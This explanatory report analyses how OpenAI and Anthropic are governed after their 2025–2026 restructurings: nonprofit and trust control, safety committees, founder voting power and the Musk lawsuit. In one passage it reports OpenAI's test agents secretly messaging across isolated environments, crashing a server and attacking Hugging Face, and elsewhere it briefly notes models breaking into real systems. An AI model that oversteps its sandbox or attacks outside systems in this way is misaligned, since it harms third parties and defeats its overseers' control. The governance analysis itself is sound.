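The directors' competence is harder to defend. They gave staff almost no explanation, hadn't secured Microsoft's support and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Toner says Altman would have undermined them if he had known what they were planning. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why they said so little afterwards. Better preparation might have kept more of the staff on their side, but it would not have changed what the staff's shares were worth or what Microsoft's licence allowed.

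### The plan the attorneys general blocked

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, had already opened reviews. They could do this because attorneys general represent a charity's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

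In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, foundations and labour leaders asked Bonta to act. Their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused OpenAI of allowing people to divert charitable assets "for private profit". OpenAI announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) still complained of "serious misconceptions" about the company's intentions. But the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits the change of plan to "engagement and prompting" from the two attorneys general.

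| | Company from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Company since October 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who controls the business? | The nonprofit | The company's own board, without the nonprofit's oversight | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation |
| What can investors earn? | A capped return | An unlimited return | An unlimited return |
| What does the nonprofit get? | Everything above the caps | Shares | 26% of the shares at closing, and a warrant for more |
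| What comes first in safety decisions? | The Charter | No fixed priority, because directors balance several interests | The mission alone |

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the new plan, on conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed version:

- The Foundation holds special "Class N" shares, which give it alone the right to appoint the company's directors. The company also needs its written approval to change the mission, sell major assets or let other new shares vote on directors.
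- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and not shareholders' finances.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can attend all its board meetings. Within a year, at least one more director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.
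- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control, a new mission or weaker Class N rights.

The rule on safety decisions is much stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who may weigh profit against harm as they see fit. It also makes the wording of the mission less important, because OpenAI's directors must put the mission first in safety decisions whether or not it contains the word "safely". Critics have emphasized the removal of that word, which Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* and Willison (2026) dates to 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*.

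A larger weakness is that the mission itself can justify taking risks. OpenAI has always believed that it must be among the leaders to achieve its mission, so a director who accepts the replacement argument could approve a dangerous release without considering profit.

The Foundation can also give up its Class N shares if its own board decides to. The attorney general would get notice but has no veto under the memorandum, so he would have to go to court to stop it.

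### What the nonprofit gave up for its shares

The restructuring changed who benefits if OpenAI succeeds. The nonprofit gave up its claim to all profits above the caps on investors' returns. Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the shares, then worth around $135 billion. It also gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Fortune.

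Suppose the business is worth *V* and the capped claims of investors and employees add up to *C*. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit would have received *V* − *C*, or nothing if *V* was less than *C*. With 26% of the shares, it gets 0.26*V*. The old arrangement was better for it only if

*V* > *C*/0.74, or about 1.35*C*.

OpenAI negotiated its caps privately, so outsiders can't calculate *C*. If it were $1 trillion, the nonprofit would be better off with shares as long as the business was worth less than $1.35 trillion. If the business were worth $10 trillion, the nonprofit's shares would be worth $2.6 trillion, but it would have had $9 trillion under the caps. The change therefore leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but worse off if it achieves the extraordinary success the caps were meant for. This explains how Transformer could report both Mowshowitz's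 argument that a fair price would have been more than half the company and OpenAI's reply that the Foundation also has a warrant.

The warrant gives the Foundation more shares only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. According to EconoTimes, by the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in shares and share rights worth another $26.8 billion. A profit cap makes investors less interested in gambling on enormous gains, but the warrant makes the Foundation, which is supposed to restrain them, more interested in doing so.

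In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) defends the restructuring by arguing that OpenAI's success now supports its charitable work. He describes the Foundation as one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations ever and commits it to spending $25 billion, first on health and on protecting society against the risks of AI. The Foundation started modestly, with about $41 million in grants in 2025. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

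### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had left the nonprofit's board in 2018, sued in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning OpenAI into a business, and that Microsoft had helped them. He wanted the court to unwind the for-profit company and send $150 billion to a charitable trust, and he wanted Altman removed.

The trial lasted three weeks. On May 18, 2026, the jury took about two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal. He said he would appeal.

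The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk was poorly placed to defend the nonprofit, since he ran a rival, xAI, and had quietly dropped its public-benefit status. But the case forced OpenAI's directors to answer questions under oath, and their answers are some of the best evidence of how the Foundation uses its power.

### What the safety committee has done

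Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said it had caused other delays by requesting more data before its final review, and that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. The testimony partly answers Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen, who told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. However, neither Kolter nor OpenAI has said publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

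The Hugging Face attack was a harder test because the models were still inside the company. Not For Private Gain lists several missed chances to stop it. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents in supposedly separate test environments were exchanging messages. On June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and the company patched it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI then took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack.

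The committee's authority covers the company's safety practices in developing models as well as in releasing them, so it could have intervened. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these warnings. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization", although the Foundation has the final say on safety.

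The Foundation's board has become slightly more independent since then. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reports that the chief executives of two financial companies, Nubank and BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a respected alignment researcher who once led that work at OpenAI, to its own board and to the safety committee. According to *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (Jordan News, 2026), he has warned that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His appointment suggests that OpenAI wasn't looking for a compliant committee.

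His appointment met the attorneys general's condition about six weeks before the deadline. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a website run by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. If all 11 voted, Christiano and Kolter would need votes from four of the other nine to remove a director of the company. Several of those nine do business with OpenAI. Taylor runs a company that builds on its models, D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer, and so are Nubank and BNY. Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in companies that deal with OpenAI. The memorandum requires most of the company's directors to be independent but lets the company's board decide which directors qualify as independent.

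### Power the Foundation might not want to use

The best argument for the restructuring is that the nonprofit's control of OpenAI would not matter if the company ran out of money. OpenAI needs an enormous amount of capital to compete, and investors were reluctant to provide it while their returns were capped. Under the new arrangement they get ordinary shares, while the Foundation keeps the right to appoint every director and to stop a release. Even Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the first plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission.

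The critics' better argument is that the Foundation has a financial incentive to avoid safety delays. Not For Private Gain estimates that new investment had reduced the Foundation's stake to about 22.3% by September 2026, worth roughly $190 billion. If a safety delay lowered the company's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $19 billion, or 19 times what it planned to spend in a year. The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' finances in a safety decision, but a director could still argue against a delay because the Foundation's wealth pays for the mission.

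A stock listing would add to this pressure. O'Brien reports that OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for one in June 2026 but said that "it may be a while". In August its finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027 or sooner, and a month later Altman made the timing depend on safety. The company was still private in December. A listing shouldn't by itself remove the Foundation's control, because only the Class N shares carry the right to appoint directors. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right, so outsiders can't check whether that right would survive a listing.

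The Foundation could still legally remove Altman, as the board did in 2023, by replacing the company's directors with people who would dismiss him. Employees and investors would probably resist even harder than they did then, because their returns are no longer capped and they have more to lose. The Foundation would also be risking its own fortune, whereas in 2023 the nonprofit had only a distant claim to profits above the caps.

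## Anthropic: an independent trust, founder control and a stock listing

OpenAI's Foundation would lose billions of dollars if a safety delay lowered OpenAI's value. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have the right to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, and they would lose nothing from a delay there because they own no shares in the company. But when Anthropic went public in November 2026, it gave its seven co-founders a majority of the vote on almost everything the trust doesn't decide. Unlike the trustees, the founders own shares, and each founder's stake was worth about $21 billion at the close of trading on November 20.

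### The design of 2023

In its 2023 account of the trust, Anthropic began with externalities, the costs and benefits that fall on outsiders. It expected ordinary corporate governance to serve the public worse as these grew, and thought AI's externalities might be larger than any before.

The company's outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, added that AI developers did not yet face the laws and norms that restrain other powerful technologies. The trust was not designed to keep Anthropic out of the AI race. The lawyers wrote that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so it needed a structure that committed it to safety and still let investors profit.

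The main terms were:

- The trust holds Class T stock, which has almost no claim on profits but elects directors. It started with one of five seats and would gain a second and a third as time passed and Anthropic raised money. It would have a majority within four years at the latest.
- Anthropic chose the first five trustees. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, for one-year terms, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.
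- Trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect its customers' confidential information.
- A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a "failsafe". It didn't say how large the majority had to be, only that the requirement would rise as the trust gained power.

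The trust is legally a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic wanted the trustees to deal with extreme events and didn't expect them to interfere in ordinary business. For example, they could make sure that its leaders had incentives to test future models for catastrophic risks rather than put being first to market above everything else. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said it wasn't ready to offer the arrangement as a model for others.

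### Who filled the seats

Two of the first five trustees had particular expertise in AI safety, and both soon left. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano left in April 2024 for the US government's AI Safety Institute, and now sits on the board of OpenAI's Foundation. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that two more of the original trustees had finished their terms. It also announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining, but he was no longer a trustee by October.

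*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees who remained and an empty fifth seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and is the only original trustee left. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October.

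The trust has mostly appointed senior executives to the board. It chose Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. In 2026 it added Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Narasimhan's appointment in April gave the trust's directors four of the seven seats, well before the deadline.

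This majority lasted about five weeks. Kreps resigned in May, and the trust had still not replaced him as of October 7, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and under the charter then in force the chief executive normally broke ties. So for more than four months, while Anthropic prepared to go public and reported that its models were breaking into real systems, Dario Amodei could have outvoted the trust's directors. The trust's right to appoint a majority didn't restrain anyone while the seat was empty, though the trustees may have had good reasons for the delay.

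### Who decides what since the listing

The table is based on the prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, and on Zinner's reading of the final November version in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026).

| Stock | Who holds it | What it decides | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No expiry date |
| Class F (one share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | When fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days |
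| Class A | Public shareholders, founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | No expiry date |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | For each employee, on joining a rival |
| Class N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon (14.6% of the company) and Google (13.4%) | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Usually becomes Class A when the holder sells to an unaffiliated buyer |

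Anthropic told buyers of its Class A shares, in a passage Lichtenberg quotes, that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". It sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, which amount to between 6% and 7% of the company. The buyers can't use those shares to elect a director against the founders' wishes.

Neither issuing new shares nor giving away their own dilutes the founders' 50.1%. Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity, which will leave them with about 2% between them and still in control of the general vote. They may also keep control of the votes on some of the shares they give away. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charitable shareholders have irrevocably handed their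 votes to Dario Amodei.

If no majority of the founders agrees how to vote, their share of the vote is divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes. If four founders wanted to sell the company and three didn't, the four would decide. But if three were in favour, three were against and one wouldn't choose, the decision would pass to investors. That might easily happen over a safety question, since the founders could sincerely disagree about the danger.

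The founders' control would end only after five of the seven had left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* says the board would then divide into three groups with three-year terms. A hostile investor could replace only about a third of the directors each year, and the trust would still choose a majority.

Anthropic tells investors only that its directors must balance public benefit against profit, and that the trust should help them do so responsibly. OpenAI's directors face a stricter rule, because in safety decisions they may consider only the mission. However, the people who appoint most of Anthropic's directors have no financial stake in how those directors strike the balance. Mowshowitz complains that the filing plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, a costly decision to hold back may later surprise investors.

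Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on that committee. The trustees have to notify the same committee before they appoint a new trustee. Zinner doesn't mention the committee having a veto, but the arrangement looks bad because an executive whom the trust is supposed to check gets advance notice of its new trustees.

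### If the board wanted to stop a profitable model

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who gets to say no when the company's mission and commercial interests conflict. Suppose a model earns Anthropic $1 billion a month, and the board's safety and risk committee (Narasimhan and Liddell) concludes that the model's safeguards don't work. The trust's four directors want to withdraw the model at once, but the founders want to keep selling it while engineers repair the safeguards.

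1. *The directors have to find out.* Most of what reaches them comes from executives. The trustees can ask questions of their own, and Anthropic must warn them before certain actions. One that loops mentions is transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Running such a model inside the company wouldn't obviously count.
2. *The board votes.* With every seat filled, the trust's directors win 4–3 and the model comes off the market. With one of their seats empty, as in October, the vote is 3–3. If the new charter kept the old rule on ties, Dario Amodei would then decide, and the model would stay on sale.
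3. *The founders try to replace the directors.* They can't. Their 50.1% elects only the other three, and only the trust can remove its own four. They can't add seats to outvote them either, because the trust's directors have to make up a majority of the authorised board.
4. *The executives refuse to carry out the decision.* The board can dismiss them. But the founders could re-elect Dario Amodei as a director even after he had lost his job as chief executive, and he would still have influence over the staff.
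5. *The founders appeal to the trustees.* The trustees could replace the four directors with people who would let the model continue. Nobody can make them do it. The power also works the other way, since if the directors gave in, the trustees could replace them with firmer ones.
6. *The founders and employees overrule the trust.* Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting them do this together. If they succeeded, they could change who chooses the board and then reverse the decision.

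On paper, then, the board wins at first, and the founders need their employees' help to reverse its decision. Directors can halt a model in an afternoon, while an organised vote to change the trust would presumably take much longer. A delay of a few weeks might be enough to repair the safeguards, which would end the dispute. The delay would be much less useful if nobody knew how to make the model safe.

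Several things would remain uncertain until somebody tried this. Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. If whoever gives that approval sided with the founders, the seat could stay empty and the board could remain deadlocked. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) also points out that the prospectus denies the trust any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. Trustees can appoint a director who is likely to be cautious, but they might be overstepping if they told directors how to vote on a particular model.

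We also can't tell from the documents whether the staff would obey. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within five days because nearly all the employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's directors would have one advantage, since they would be withdrawing a model and not necessarily dismissing a popular chief executive. They would probably lose that advantage if the dispute reached the fourth step.

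Whether this structure favours caution depends on whom the trustees choose as directors. If the founders wanted to halt the model and the trust's directors wanted to keep selling it, the trust's directors would win by the same 4–3 vote.

### Is the trust powerless?

Critics worried about the failsafe long before the listing. They argued that shareholders with the power to abolish the trust may never need to use it, because trustees who know they could lose their powers would avoid doing anything shareholders dislike. Outsiders would then see no conflict between them. The critics also found it suspicious that Anthropic kept the terms secret, because publishing a strong agreement would have helped its reputation.

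The terms were still secret in late October, when Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, called the trust opaque. The charter was already public, and it required the trust's consent to convert the Class T stock into ordinary shares, so loops inferred that any way around the trustees had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. Four days after the Bilanz article, Anthropic published that agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits to its prospectus.

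Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that the trust will run it only once enough of them have left. This is less alarming than the critics feared in one respect, because outside investors can't easily remove the trust. Amazon and Google, the largest outside owners, have no general vote, and public shareholders can't outvote the founders. But the founders and employees can overrule the trust, and in the hypothetical they are the people the board is trying to restrain.

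The trust is therefore a stronger check when the company is divided than when it is united. If half the staff shared the directors' fears, the founders might not get the votes they needed, and asking for them would make an internal argument public. But if nearly everyone at Anthropic had persuaded themselves that the model was safe, or that a rival would release something worse, the trust would have little effect, even though self-justification is most dangerous then.

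Mowshowitz's other complaint is that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The list of trustees supports him, since none of the four is known for alignment research, although Stubbs has the scientific training to follow a technical argument. The best reply is that trustees choose directors, and judging whether someone will stand up to a chief executive depends more on experience with institutions than on knowledge of neural networks. Bernanke, for example, has made decisions under pressure. But a trustee who can't assess a warning about an internal model has to rely on someone who can, and most of those people work for Anthropic. An alignment researcher with no ties to the company would be an obvious choice for the empty fifth seat.

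Some legal scholars have the opposite worry, that guardians of a mission can do great damage when nobody can remove them. One of them, Fried, gave Fortune (2026) the example of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker whose independent board was a constant problem for its owner, Unilever. US states withdrew almost $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, and Fried said that the people responsible "couldn't easily be removed". Fried called the arrangement ill-considered and assumed that nobody would copy it, but Fortune sees the same problem in OpenAI's old structure. To critics who share this worry, the failsafe is the best part of Anthropic's design. Any power to overrule bad trustees can also be used against good ones, so Anthropic can't fully satisfy both kinds of critic.

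### The case for founder control

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the extra votes were meant to shield the founders from outside shareholders. They would be the first such votes held by Anthropic's leaders. In September the company asked its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by KSL, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

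The argument has some force. Without the founders' share, investors who disliked a costly delay could elect three directors, pass shareholder proposals and perhaps gather enough votes to weaken the trust. The founders' share prevents all of this unless the founders agree to it or can't decide. They could therefore give up a year's profit for safety without fearing for their jobs, provided the trust's directors supported them.

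But the protection covers only outside pressure. If the share price fell by 10%, each founder would lose about $2.1 billion on paper. After giving away 80% of their shares, each would still lose about $430 million, and the causes that received the rest would lose money too. The pledges reduce the founders' financial interest in racing without removing it, and they don't affect ambition or the belief that Anthropic must stay in front.

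Founder control is also fairly common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years of trading, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. Investors may therefore be happy to leave founders in charge, but those returns are not evidence about safety. Anthropic is unusual in that its founders chose to share control with a trust.

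### What the listing changed

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's governance, but in one way the proceeds eased that pressure. Zinner reports that Anthropic will keep about $117 billion from the sale, and a later fall in the share price won't reduce that sum. Mowshowitz counted another $131 billion already on hand. Together that is about three and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year from October 2026. Anthropic could withdraw a profitable model for several months and still pay for its computers, which would have been far harder for a start-up between funding rounds.

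Anthropic's suppliers can pressure it more directly than its shareholders can. Five of the seven companies in the private share sale sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, and their contracts give them rights that their non-voting shares don't. Rijo reports that Google can tie some of its funding to revenue targets, so a halt that cut revenue might cost Anthropic that money as well. Google and AMD gave up a little of this leverage when they bought shares, because $12.5 billion that Anthropic could previously have drawn only under certain conditions is now its cash. Zinner cautions that the existence of these rights doesn't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

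The listing could make employees more or less willing to support a pause. They can now look up the value of their shares every day, and their votes may decide whether the founders can overrule the trust. An employee worried about the share price might support the founders to protect it. But once staff are free to sell on the open market, they don't depend on a single deal, as OpenAI's employees did when Altman's dismissal threatened their share sale in 2023. Someone who has already sold enough to live on has less to lose financially by voting for a pause or resigning.

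Outsiders have clearly gained from disclosure. The trust agreement became public only because of the stock listing, three years after Anthropic first described it, and the successive prospectuses also included the company's warnings about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) commits the company to a new edition every year, twice as often as Delaware law requires, and ends with comments from the trustees. These comments would be more useful if the trustees reported which decisions they had questioned and what they had been refused. But a trustee with serious doubts about a model now has another reason not to voice them publicly, because a single sentence could cut the company's market value by billions of dollars.
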